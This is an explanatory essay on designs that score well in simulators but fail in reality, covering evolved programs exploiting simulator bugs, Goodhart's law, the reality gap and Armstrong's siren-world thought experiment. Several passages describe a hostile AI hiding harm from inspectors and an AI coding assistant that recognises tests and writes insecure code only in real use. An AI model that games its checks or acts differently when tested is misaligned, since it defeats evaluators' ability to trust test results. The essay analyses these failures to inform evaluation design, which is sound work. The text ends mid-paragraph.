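# Designs that look safe in simulation and behave differently in reality: deliberate deception and blind selection

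## Checking a design by simulating it

Engineers often test a design in a simulator before they build or use it. A simulator is usually a computer program, and sometimes a laboratory rig, that runs the design under conditions like those it will meet in reality. Some designs do well in the simulator and badly in reality. This can happen because whoever produced the design knew where the simulator was wrong and exploited the error. It can also happen without anyone knowing about the error, when an automatic procedure tries thousands of candidates and keeps the ones that perform best in the simulator.

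In 1997, Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, ran into an accidental case while trying to evolve control software for the brake that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. Evolving software means starting with random programs and repeatedly varying them and selecting among them. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls how hard the brake presses on the drums as the cable runs out. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the story in a collection of anecdotes supplied by the researchers involved, including Feldt. The problem looked hard, and Feldt expected to wait many generations for a decent program. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, and they braked even simulated heavy bombers very efficiently.

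Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the physics simulator. It miscalculated the force at the moment when the hook takes the cable. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a force too large for that space rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after its highest reading. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot, and so a perfect score. The evolved programs got this score by braking with an enormous force, which the simulator recorded as zero but which would have wrecked the aircraft on a real deck.

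Suppose an engineer on the project had known about the overflow, wanted a bad brake to pass, and written the same program by hand. It would get the same score in the simulator as the evolved program and do the same damage on the deck. The difference is that the engineer understood the simulator's error and deliberately exploited it, while the evolved program survived only because it scored well. Specialists in reliable software already make this distinction. In the doctoral thesis *Biomimetic Software Engineering*, Feldt (2002) cites a standard scheme that sorts faults partly by whether they are accidental or deliberate, but leaves the deliberate ones aside as a matter for security.

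### The parts of a check

Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, describes the brake project in detail, though there the aircraft land on a runway and not on a carrier. The simulator was a simple mechanical model. Given the mass and speed of an incoming aircraft and a program to control the brake, it calculated the aircraft's position, speed and deceleration and the forces at work. The program had to keep within four limits:

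- the aircraft had to stop within 335 metres;
- the force on the cable could not exceed 360 kilonewtons;
- the pilot could not feel a deceleration of more than 2.8g;
- the force on the hook had to stay below what the aircraft's structure could bear.

A program received penalty points for breaking a limit. Its score was the sum of its penalties over all the test landings, so a perfect program scored zero.

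The checker consists of the simulator, the measurements taken from it, and the rule that turns those measurements into a verdict. A bad design can get past any of the three. In the aircraft case, the simulator's arithmetic was wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) gives an example where the rule is wrong. A simulated robot pushes a part into a fixture, and the rule counts a success once the part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

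A score carries more information than a pass or a fail. Feldt penalized a program that let the aircraft reach the end of the tape at full speed more than one that nearly stopped it, although both had failed. The difference mattered because Feldt was running a search, which is any procedure that tries candidates and uses their scores to decide what to try next. His search kept a population of 1,000 programs for 200 generations. In each generation, programs with better scores were more likely to pass on their parts. The search recombined those parts into new programs and altered some of them at random.

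Feldt wrote in the 1998 paper that it was "crucial" for the evaluation environment to be free from errors, since it evaluates every program and is therefore a single point of failure. The published runs look ordinary compared with the 1997 surprise, presumably because the overflow was gone by then. The best of 80 evolved programs still failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the worst failed 3,609. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), Feldt noted that none of 400 evolved programs had broken the limit on cable force in simulation, and suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might do. That advice is sensible if the simulated forces are right, but a simulator that recorded enormous forces as zero would have supported it too.

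### The reality gap

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, evolved walking controllers for a small four-legged robot in simulation, scoring each by the distance it covered in ten seconds, and then ran the winners on the real robot. The best controllers from ten runs averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 millimetres in reality. The standard deviation in reality was 425 millimetres, so some of them must have barely moved. The simulator handled slipping feet poorly, so any gait that relied on complicated contact with the ground behaved differently on the real robot.

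Roboticists call this difference the reality gap, though usage varies. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) reserve that term for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and call the difference in results the performance gap. They define the performance gap as |Jₛ(π) − Jᵣ(π)|, where π is the policy controlling the robot and Jₛ and Jᵣ are its expected total rewards in simulation and in reality. Someone approving a design cares mostly about the difference in results, which is what "reality gap" meant in older usage and what Mouret and colleagues mean by it.

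The absolute value in the formula hides the direction of the error, which matters here. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false confidence" for cases where a simulator is easier than reality and hides a real failure, and "false alarms" for cases where it reports failures that would never occur. Feldt's overflow produced false confidence. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a very similar numerical fault in PhysX, a widely used physics engine, can produce false alarms. In one of their tests, a simulated robot puts a can into a basket. Because of a fixed threshold in the engine's collision detection, the can registers as sunk about two centimetres into the basket's thin wall when it isn't touching the wall. The engine corrects this imaginary overlap within a single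 time step, the can shoots off (in one episode its speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second), and the benchmark records a failure. With a smaller threshold, the same robot model succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials, against 89 before. The fault could also raise the score, because an ejected can occasionally fell back into the basket and counted as a success.

### Why no simulator is complete

Feldt's simulator advanced in steps of 62.5 milliseconds. The fastest aircraft in the tests came in at 100 metres per second, so it travelled more than six metres between calculations, and the simulator did not calculate the forces in between. Shorter steps are generally more accurate but, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, they take more computing time, so every simulator compromises between accuracy and speed. Searches can exploit the gaps between steps. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures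 that evolved to sink into the ground between two coarse steps and move using the upward push that corrected their position.

Simulators can leave out some physics altogether. The brake simulator left out the inertia of the hydraulic system and the way an elastic tape makes an aircraft bounce back and forth. Neither omission was careless. A simulator is useful because it is simpler and faster than the real system, so its designers have to choose what to drop. Aljalbout and colleagues list what robot simulators commonly drop or simplify, including links that bend under load, batteries whose voltage sags when a motor pulls hard, and parts that wear.

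The test conditions are also finite. During evolution, each program was tested on 25 landings. The final test had 10,000, on a grid of 100 masses and 100 speeds, but it varied only mass and speed and did not include wind or a worn hook.

Listing such gaps and closing them one at a time works up to a point for known omissions, but not for those nobody has thought of. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, argues that the deeper problem with exploited simulator bugs is a failure of abstraction, and that the false assumptions behind them are mostly "details that simply never occurred to the designer". I expect the overflow was one of these details, since nobody writes into a specification that large forces must stay large.

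Since the early days of evolved robots, researchers have disagreed about how much this matters in practice. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it a "near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested that warning in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, using a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They measured its sensors and motors, built the simulator from the measurements, and evolved controllers under three levels of random noise: none, the level observed in the real robot, and double that level. When the simulated noise matched the real robot's, the controllers behaved almost identically in simulation and in reality. The paper adds that this robot is probably far easier to simulate than most.

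Even for the walking robot with the large gap between simulation and reality, the simulator was accurate for many gaits. Mouret and colleagues ran 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the real machine to compare the two across the whole range of gaits. Many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both, but the simulator was badly wrong about others that it scored just as highly. Mouret and colleagues remark that most engineers know roughly where their simulation tools are inaccurate and avoid relying on them there. An optimisation algorithm can't do this unless somebody builds that knowledge into it.

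### Why designs go through simulators anyway

The most obvious reason to check designs in simulation is the number of tests required. A single run of Feldt's search tested a thousand programs on 25 landings each in every one of 200 generations. That makes about five million landings, more than any airfield could stage. In simulation, all 80 runs took five days on one large computer.

Safety is the other reason to use simulation. Showing with statistical confidence that a self-driving car kills no more people than human drivers do would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues. A change to the software can mean gathering new evidence. The road tests would also expose other people to the failures that the testers are looking for, whereas a simulator can repeat the same near-collision a thousand times without hurting anyone.

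For many designs, simulation is only a first filter, and a real trial follows in which a failure does limited harm. If a walking robot covers only a third of the predicted distance, its makers lose an afternoon. A new aircraft brake can make its first real stop on a weighted sled instead of a crewed aircraft, and a brake that wrecks the sled is rejected. In cases like these the reality gap is expensive and annoying, but the first real trial exposes it, and whether the flaw was accidental or deliberate makes little difference to the people on the runway.

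For some designs, even the first trial can do serious harm. On 1 March 1954 the United States carried out a thermonuclear test called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The planners expected about 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), but the explosion yielded 15. That was almost double even their estimated maximum, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the scientists had underestimated how much the lithium deuteride fuel would add to the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours and gave some 665 residents excessive doses of radiation.

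The calculation that predicted Bravo's yield was wrong because of an ordinary omission of physics. Nobody had tried to fool it, and no search had picked the device out of thousands for its score. But the trial that revealed the omission was itself the accident. When a design's first real trial can do this kind of harm, simulation is the last check before the harm occurs. Whoever reads the result has to decide how far to trust it, and that may depend on where the design came from. A high score could be accurate. It could also come from a long search that selected the design because the simulator's errors favored it, or from a designer who knew about those errors and chose the design to exploit them.

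This raises three questions about the two ways a bad design can pass. How does each work, step by step? How much knowledge of the checker, how much access to its results and how many attempts does each need? And can anyone detect either before the design is in use, using only the design, its scores and any record of how it came about?

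## Two ways a bad design can pass

Both ways of passing appear in a thought experiment where the designs are whole future worlds and a group of people checks them. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong (2014) asked readers to imagine a superintelligent AI that is hostile to people and hides its hostility from them.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

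The AI's makers allow it only to design future worlds and present them for inspection, each with a plan for bringing it about. If the inspectors approve a world, the plan goes ahead and works exactly as described. The AI has to do all of this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to present.

The inspectors judge by what Armstrong calls inspection criteria, which include their values, the ways they look into a world, the measures they use to summarise it, and any clever schemes for finding out what is really going on. These criteria are far simpler than a future world, so the AI designs a world that satisfies them and packs as much misery as possible into the parts they don't cover. Armstrong calls this a siren world, and describes one that might also fool Armstrong. At first it looks complicated and rather frightening, with a hint of something that deserves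 a closer look. The inspector digs deeper and finds half-formed ideas about a good life spelled out and confirmed. Each doubt the inspector examines turns into more evidence of how well the AI understands human values. All the while, the suffering is hidden at a level of complexity that no human mind can reach.

Armstrong then removes the AI from the argument. If a hostile AI could design such a world, that world is already one of the possible worlds. An unconstrained search through all of them would eventually find it, and it would fool the inspectors just as well.

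A search that finds siren worlds will also find very good ones, which Armstrong concedes may be more common because they need neither misery nor a vast apparatus to conceal it. Another danger is what Armstrong calls a marketing world, which ranks highest because the search rewarded seeming good. It doesn't deliberately hide anything, but it may be terrible in every other respect. Armstrong compares two superintelligences, one with a population of independent, happy people whom it mostly leaves alone, the other with human-like puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. If both know the scale that an outside observer will use, the puppets will score higher, because people who are really happy don't spend their days proving it to an observer.

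More layers of inspection don't remove the problem. If the inspectors give each world a summary score, then run an automated check, then take a quick look themselves, the search will favour worlds that pass all three.

Armstrong proposes searching less, either by picking at random among the worlds that seem acceptable or by ranking only a limited number. In the post's comments, Armstrong supposes that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A random draw of 10¹⁰² worlds should contain about a hundred acceptable ones and almost certainly no siren or marketing world. A draw of 10¹²¹ should contain about ten siren or marketing worlds, and one of those will rank highest. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the number of candidates matters so much when the highest-scoring one is chosen.

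### Whether a top score is a bad sign

One reader objected that the argument shows less than it seems to. Let A be how good a world really is and B its score on inspection. The world with the highest B is probably not the one with the highest A, but that doesn't make it a bad world. Lowering the standard on B lets in some worlds that are better on A and others that are worse. If B is the best available estimate of A, the world with the highest B should still be the best choice.

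Armstrong accepted that the reasoning needed a further step, and added that effort put into increasing B is often taken away from A. If A is apples and B is bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

Later mathematical work supports each of them under different conditions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a score that is the sum of a true value V and an error X. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They raise the passing threshold t and ask what happens to the average true value of the candidates that still pass. Suppose first that the error has nothing to do with the value. If very large errors are extremely rare, and the value has no upper limit, then the average value of the passing candidates grows without limit too. But if the error is heavy-tailed,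 meaning that enormous errors turn up now and then, and the value is not, the result is

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

The highest scorers are on average no better or worse than candidates picked at random, because an enormous score nearly always comes from an enormous error, which carries no information about the candidate's true value.

This partly supports the objection. The reader compared the top scorer with a random acceptable world, which has already passed a moderate threshold. Under the same assumptions, a moderate threshold raises the average value because many candidates pass it on merit, but that advantage fades as the threshold rises further. Stopping early would then be good advice even if apples and bananas never competed.

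In many real cases the error does depend on the goal. The enormous force that earned Feldt's brake program a perfect score would also have wrecked the aircraft. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. They construct a case where the worst candidates tend to have the largest errors, and prove that raising the score threshold drives the expected goal down to its minimum. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law. Dependence isn't always harmful, though. In their benign form, goal and error both follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error. Stricter selection then keeps improving the goal, whatever the correlation between goal and error, although the score becomes less and less informative among the top candidates.

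Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give what is in effect a formal version of the apples and bananas example. A website's recommendation system affects four things its owners value: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, but the owners measure only revenue and engagement. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If the system gives each a value of 5, the measured total is 10 and the true total is 20. If it puts everything into revenue and engagement and lets the other two fall to zero, the measured total rises to about 14 and the true total falls to the same figure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this kind of optimisation converges, every unmeasured attribute ends at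 its lowest possible level, because the system can trade away whatever remains above that level for a higher score. The damage depends on how low that level is.

Armstrong returned to the question in *All I know is Goodhart*, which separates the fact that a measure is imperfect from the claim that maximising it does harm. If the errors are equally likely to run in either direction, maximising the measure is the best anyone can do. People worry about maximising a measure because they know something about which way its errors run. For example, a factory that maximises straight pieces of metal, as a stand-in for nails, will make very few nails. *When Goodharting is optimal*, from December 2019, goes further towards the objector's view and argues that some behaviour that looks like exploiting a measure is optimal.

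For a physical design, the worry is strongest when the changes that raise its score also weaken it in ways the simulator doesn't model. For example, a search for the lightest bracket, run in a simulator that leaves out metal fatigue, will tend to remove the metal that would have resisted fatigue.

### The two routes, and plain luck

A modelling designer has a model of how the checker works and uses it to choose a design that will pass. Examples are the hostile AI in Armstrong's story and the engineer who knows about the overflow and writes a bad brake program by hand. Blind selection keeps the candidates that score best on the checker, without using any model of how the checker works. It produces marketing worlds, and it can also find a siren world that nobody designed.

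A bad design can also pass by luck. Somebody produces a single design without considering the simulator's errors and submits it once, and one of those errors happens to make it pass. If one bad design in a thousand would pass this way, a search that tries a thousand bad designs independently and keeps any that pass has a 63% chance of finding at least one, even though each candidate is no more likely to pass than the single submission.

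The three cases differ in what happens if someone corrects the simulator's error before the work begins. The designer who would have been lucky produces the same design, and it fails. Blind selection ends up with a different design without needing to learn about the correction, because the scores it relies on have changed. A modelling designer who hears of the correction will also choose differently, perhaps without running any trials. One who hasn't heard, and who gets no feedback, will submit the old design and fail.

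Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) make a similar distinction in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Two of their categories require only selection. In regressional Goodhart, the score equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting high scores also selects favourable noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds. For example, they note that wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than the gauges can handle. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, who may act knowing which metric the regulator will use. But a modelling designer need not have hostile goals, since an engineer who exploits a known error may only want to meet a deadline.

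Another reader of Armstrong's post suggested that all this was simply overfitting, which happens when a model fits the noise in its data. Armstrong replied that the two are close but not the same, because the search has fitted the wrong target, finding worlds that people will approve of instead of good ones. Because of this difference, repeating a test may not catch the problem. A score inflated by random noise will usually drop on a second run, but Feldt's simulator would have given the same brake program the same perfect score every time.

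### How a design came to pass and what it does

The route by which a design arose is separate from what the design does. An error-fitted design behaves the same way everywhere, but the simulator scores it too highly because it models the design incorrectly. A test-recognising design behaves differently under test conditions than outside them, so it needs some cue that differs between the two, such as the length of a run or the position of a steering wheel.

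Each route can lead to either kind of design. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each route to the test-recognising kind, and the aircraft brake illustrates both routes to the other kind.

| | Error-fitted | Test-recognising |
|---|---|---|
| **Modelled** | An engineer who knows about the overflow writes a brake program that exploits it (hypothetical) | Volkswagen's diesel software, which detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode |
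| **Selected** | Feldt's evolved brake program, which exploited the same overflow | Digital organisms that evolved to replicate fast except when under test |

Kovařík and colleagues list several more products that people deliberately built to behave differently under test. Some smartphones raise their performance when they run a common benchmark. Computer viruses are designed to tell real targets from the decoy machines that antivirus companies set up. HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing, but the company programmed a firmware update to make the printers start rejecting them several months later.

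Test recognition does not prove intent. The organisms behaved differently under test, although neither they nor the evolutionary process that produced them had any concept of a test. An investigator who finds this behaviour in a design has learned something important about it, but still has to find out where the behaviour came from.

The reverse mistake is to clear a designer because the design contains no test detection. The handwritten brake program never checks whether it is running in a simulator, and it brakes too hard both there and on the runway. A reviewer could read every line and find only a bad program, possibly identical to the evolved one. Evidence of the engineer's intent would be in their notes or memory.

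Armstrong's siren world is also error-fitted, because its hidden misery exists whether or not anyone is looking. If we remove the AI from the story, the world moves from the top row of the table to the bottom row, even though nothing in the world changes.

### Knowing about an error and saying nothing

Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose an engineer runs an ordinary search in good faith and gets a brake program with a perfect score. While writing up the result, the engineer notices the overflow, realises that it explains the score, and submits the program without mentioning it.

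Philosophers disagree about whether silence of this kind is deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A stricter version adds that the deceiver must bring about the evidence the false belief is based on. In a 1977 paper, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also counted deception by omission, in which one person allows another to acquire or keep a false belief. A contrary view is that preventing someone from learning a truth only keeps that person "in the dark", and that ignorance is different from error.

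The contrary view doesn't help the engineer much. Anyone who reads the perfect score will wrongly believe that the brake is safe, which is more than a gap in their knowledge. If the engineer submits the program in order to mislead readers with its score, even the stricter definition seems to apply, because the submission produces the evidence. A colleague who notices the overflow and keeps quiet, but has no part in the submission, is a deceiver only on the broader view.

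To tell the two routes apart, we only need to ask whether knowing about the error changed what the engineer submitted to the checker. The search found the program blindly. If the engineer would have submitted it anyway, it passed through blind selection, and the engineer also withheld a warning. If the engineer had a sounder program but chose this one because the overflow would get it past the checker, a modelling designer made the final choice. The same design could pass by either route.

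### Acting as if strategic

Biologists and philosophers of biology have long had to describe deception without intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Nobody supposes that the females plan what the males will believe. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, propose that a trait is deceptive because its function is to mislead, and that no intention is needed. They also insist that any good account must distinguish deception from mere error.

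Applied to designs, this account would put the evolved brake program closer to the firefly than to an honest mistake. The program is there because the simulator wrongly rated it as safe and the search therefore kept it. A bad design that passes by luck has no such history of selection. On this reading, blind selection can produce something that deserves to be called deception, although many philosophers would reserve the word for intentional acts.

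Kovařík and colleagues set aside the question of what to call it and ask when a test stops being informative. They argue that an AI system need not have desires, consciousness or true understanding for a test of it to fail, as long as it behaves as if it were reasoning strategically. Their clearest example is that some weeds have evolved to look like the crops they grow among, because for generations people pulled up the ones that looked different. Farmers leave these weeds in the ground even though the weeds have no strategy.

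A calculation in the same paper shows why the origin of the behaviour doesn't affect how much an evaluator can learn from testing. Suppose an evaluator thinks an AI coding assistant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that an unsafe one would write insecure code 1% of the time, whatever the circumstances. After 1,000 tests without a fault, the odds that it is unsafe fall below 1 in 20,000. Suppose instead that an unsafe assistant can always tell a test from real use and writes insecure code only in real use. Safe and unsafe assistants will both pass every test, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many tests are run. The arithmetic is the same whether the assistant reasoned its way to this behaviour, a programmer put it there or a selection process happened to favour it.

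Kovařík and colleagues conclude that evaluators should design tests to withstand strategic behaviour unless they have compelling evidence that the system's relevant abilities are limited and that nothing else, such as selective pressure, is producing behaviour that looks strategic. An evaluator who could establish both would still have to worry about error-fitted designs. The brake program, for example, did the same thing in every landing, so it passed without acting as if it were strategic.

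## How selection alone fits a design to its checker

In blind selection, a program repeatedly makes varied copies of its current candidates, the checker scores the copies, and the program keeps the best scorers as parents for the next round. Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, used this method in 1994 to evolve virtual creatures built from connected blocks, with a small network of simulated neurons to move the joints. A typical population had 300 creatures. In each generation the top fifth survived, and altered or recombined copies of them replaced the rest, with the highest scorers leaving the most offspring. A run of 100 generations tested about 24,000 creatures.

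The loop keeps no record of why a creature scored well, so one that gains from an error in the simulator is as likely to become a parent as one that gets the same score by moving well. Its offspring inherit whatever earned the score, and further small changes can increase the gain from the error.

Lehman and colleagues describe how Sims scored simulated creatures by their average ground speed over ten seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they gained speed by falling over, some with a somersault. Sims stopped this by letting each creature collapse and settle before timing began. A real body of that shape would have fallen just as fast, so the simulated physics was right and the problem was the scoring rule.

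In the swimming trials, the simulator calculated motion in short steps, using a simple method that worked well for ordinary movements but built up errors in very fast ones. Creatures that twitched small body parts rapidly gained energy from these errors and shot through the water. The twitch probably developed gradually. A creature with a slight tremor would have swum a little faster than its rivals and left more offspring, some of which would have trembled faster still. In the jumping trials, creatures that knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way triggered a fault in the collision code, which threw them into the air.

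The size of Nick Cheney's soft robots affected how accurately the simulator ran. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. The long steps let them sink into the ground, and the corrective push described earlier made them vibrate quickly across the surface. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, added damping where a robot touched the ground, and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

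Repairs like these don't always solve the problem. William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists on a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model had not ruled out. They corrected the model, and the next search found arrangements that scored excellently but broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

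### Why a longer search can return a worse design

A simple calculation shows how the size of a search affects which design gets picked. Suppose that one random candidate in 1,000 is sound and passes the check. One in 1,000,000 is bad but outscores every sound one because of an error in the simulator, and the rest fail. A designer draws some number of candidates and picks the highest scorer.

| Candidates drawn | Chance that at least one is sound | Chance that the top scorer is the bad kind |
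|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

With 100 candidates, the bad design almost never appears, but nine times in ten no design passes. With a million, the bad design appears 63% of the time, and when it does, picking the top score selects it, even though the same pool contains about 1,000 sound designs. The chance of ending with a sound design peaks at 99.2% with about 7,000 candidates and falls with each additional candidate after that.

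Now suppose the designer takes the first candidate that passes. Among candidates that pass, sound ones outnumber bad ones by 1,000 to 1, so the designer gets a bad design about once in 1,001 times, however many candidates they could have drawn. Drawing a million and choosing at random among those that pass gives the same odds. A large pool is dangerous only when the designer ranks the candidates and takes the top one, which is why Armstrong proposed choosing at random among acceptable worlds or ranking only a few.

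Sound designs differ in quality, so stopping at the first one to pass will usually yield an ordinary one. If the designer sets the pass mark higher than any sound design can score, the first candidate to pass is certain to be bad.

The calculation assumes that candidates are independent random draws, which in an evolutionary search is true only of the first generation. Later candidates descend from high scorers. If some of those high scorers already benefit slightly from the simulator's error, bad designs become far more common than one in a million. But if only the complete bad design benefits, the search may never get close to it.

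### How common such reversals are

The example assumed that some bad design outscores the sound ones. Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act, has examined when a simulator must contain such a reversal. The simulator in this work is often a world model, which another program has learned from recorded data. Logan Bhamidipaty and co-authors define model exploitation in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) by two inequalities. With Jᵣ and Jₛ again standing for a policy's expected total reward in reality and in simulation, a simulator is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

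Jᵣ(π) > Jᵣ(π′) and Jₛ(π′) > Jₛ(π).

A simulator is exploitable if it ranks a worse policy above one that is better in reality. Only the order of the policies matters, so a simulator could exaggerate every reward tenfold without being exploitable.

The main theorem covers stochastic policies, which choose each action with some probability. It applies to any set that contains some policy and every slight adjustment of it. On such a set, unless every policy earns the same reward, the simulator either ranks all the policies exactly as reality does or reverses at least one pair. No practical simulator is likely to get every comparison right, so exploitation is essentially unavoidable on these sets.

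The proof compares the direction of policy change that raises the real reward fastest with the direction that raises the simulated reward fastest. If these directions differ at all, some small adjustment raises one reward and lowers the other, so the two rewards rank the original and adjusted policies in opposite orders. If the directions match throughout even a small region, the form of the reward functions implies that the rankings agree everywhere.

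Restricting the search to good policies doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem also holds for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best. A finite list of policies may happen to contain no reversal, but the paper found no simple condition that guarantees the existence of an imperfect simulator without reversals, and it leaves the question open.

The theorem proves only that a reversed pair of policies exists. It doesn't prove that the difference between the two is large, or that a search will end up with the worse one. A reversal between two excellent brakes whose stopping distances differ by a millimetre would satisfy the definition, even though it would harm nobody.

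Large reversals can also occur in simulators that predict each step very accurately. The paper includes a two-state example that works like a machine that earns one point for every step it keeps running. The machine runs forever on setting A, but on setting B it has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step. The simulator swaps the two settings, so its predictions for a single step are off by at most one percentage point.

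The effect of this small error depends on how far ahead the designer looks. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. The number of steps that count is then roughly 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon. If γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. In reality, setting A then earns 100 points and B about 50, but the simulator reverses these scores. A designer who trusts the simulator picks B and loses about half the reward, although every single prediction was nearly right.

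### The safe horizon

Because tiny reversals are almost inevitable, the paper also asks when large ones can be ruled out. It calls a simulator ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, π leads by more than ε in reality and π′ leads by more than ε in the simulator. Let δ be the simulator's largest one-step error, meaning the most by which it misjudges the probability of what happens next, in any situation and after any action. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the safe horizon is

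H(ε, δ) = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If the effective horizon is no longer than H, no pair of policies has a reversal larger than ε. For a one-step error of 1% and a tolerance of one point, H is 11 steps. The machine is exactly at this limit. With a horizon of 11 steps, the better setting earns 11 points and the worse one earns 10.

A rougher rule sets the limit at √(ε/δ), which gives 10 steps here. Because of the square root, cutting the simulator's error a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, extends the safe horizon only about ninefold, to 101 steps.

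The guarantee holds for every policy, so it would protect against a search of any length, and even against a designer who knew all the simulator's errors. However, it depends on the simulator's worst error anywhere. Feldt's brake simulator was presumably adequate for ordinary forces and completely wrong about enormous ones. If that simulator fitted the paper's framework, which covers only systems with finitely many states and actions, δ would be about 1 and the safe horizon would shrink to 1 + ε steps. The bound can also be very cautious. In one of the paper's examples, with a horizon of ten steps, it rules out only reversals above 8.79 points, while the largest actual reversal is 0.66 points.

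Measuring the worst error directly would require knowing how reality behaves everywhere, so Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, estimate it. They train several world models on the same system and treat disagreement among them as a sign that data are scarce and predictions unreliable. They stop a simulated run when it enters a region where the models disagree, or when it has gone on long enough for small uncertainties to add up. With this method, a small unicycle robot learned to race and clearly outperformed a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real-world data.

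Another approach is to repair the model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of simulated runs and asking which is more physically realistic. Asking which run does the task better might reinforce the model's errors. In the paper's illustration, for example, people might choose a run that reaches the goal of a maze in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. The method concentrates its questions on parts of the model with high uncertainty. In an experiment on ten-by-ten mazes, which used a program in place of human judges, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%.

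Both methods work best where the model's errors coincide with its uncertainty. A handwritten simulator may be wrong without any sign of uncertainty. Two copies of Feldt's program would both have calculated the enormous force as zero, so comparing their results would not have exposed the error.

### Wings and proteins that failed when built

The creatures and soft robots were tested only in simulation. In *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019) evolved flapping wings in simulation, built 13 of them from carbon rods and thin film, and measured their lift on a test rig. The search favored wings that produced a lot of lift for little power and torque. The simulator modeled a wing as a row of flat blades joined by springs. This model was fast enough to test many designs, but it left out how a wing interacts with the air it disturbed on its previous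 stroke.

Of the 13 wings, the one with the highest predicted lift, 13.9 grams, produced 4.4 grams, while the one with the lowest prediction, 2.9 grams, produced 10.1 grams, more than any other. These two wings satisfy both inequalities that define model exploitation. The six most complex wings all fell far short of their predictions, which ranged from 5.4 to 13.9 grams, with measured lift of 1.8 to 4.5 grams.

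Rosser and colleagues think the long, narrow wings had over-fitted to inaccuracies in the simulator, while some of the simpler wings benefited from the air effect missing from it. Alternatively, the simulator may overrate all large wings, including any drawn by hand, because each additional blade adds its own error. The study can't separate the two explanations because every large wing built for it came from the search. Even if the second is right, selection may have made the problem worse by favouring the large wings that the simulator overrated. The search was still useful, since three of the evolved wings produced more lift than the best hand-designed one.

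Protein design provides a clearer case, because the researchers could keep the shapes that a search had found and replace only the sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. AlphaFold2 is a neural network that predicts this shape from the sequence of amino acids. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (2022), Wicky, Milles and colleagues used it to design proteins whose copies would assemble into symmetric rings. They began with a random sequence, changed it repeatedly, and kept or rejected changes based on the network's confidence in the predicted structure and a measure of symmetry. After a few hundred steps, the search usually settled on a sequence with a confidently predicted, symmetric structure.

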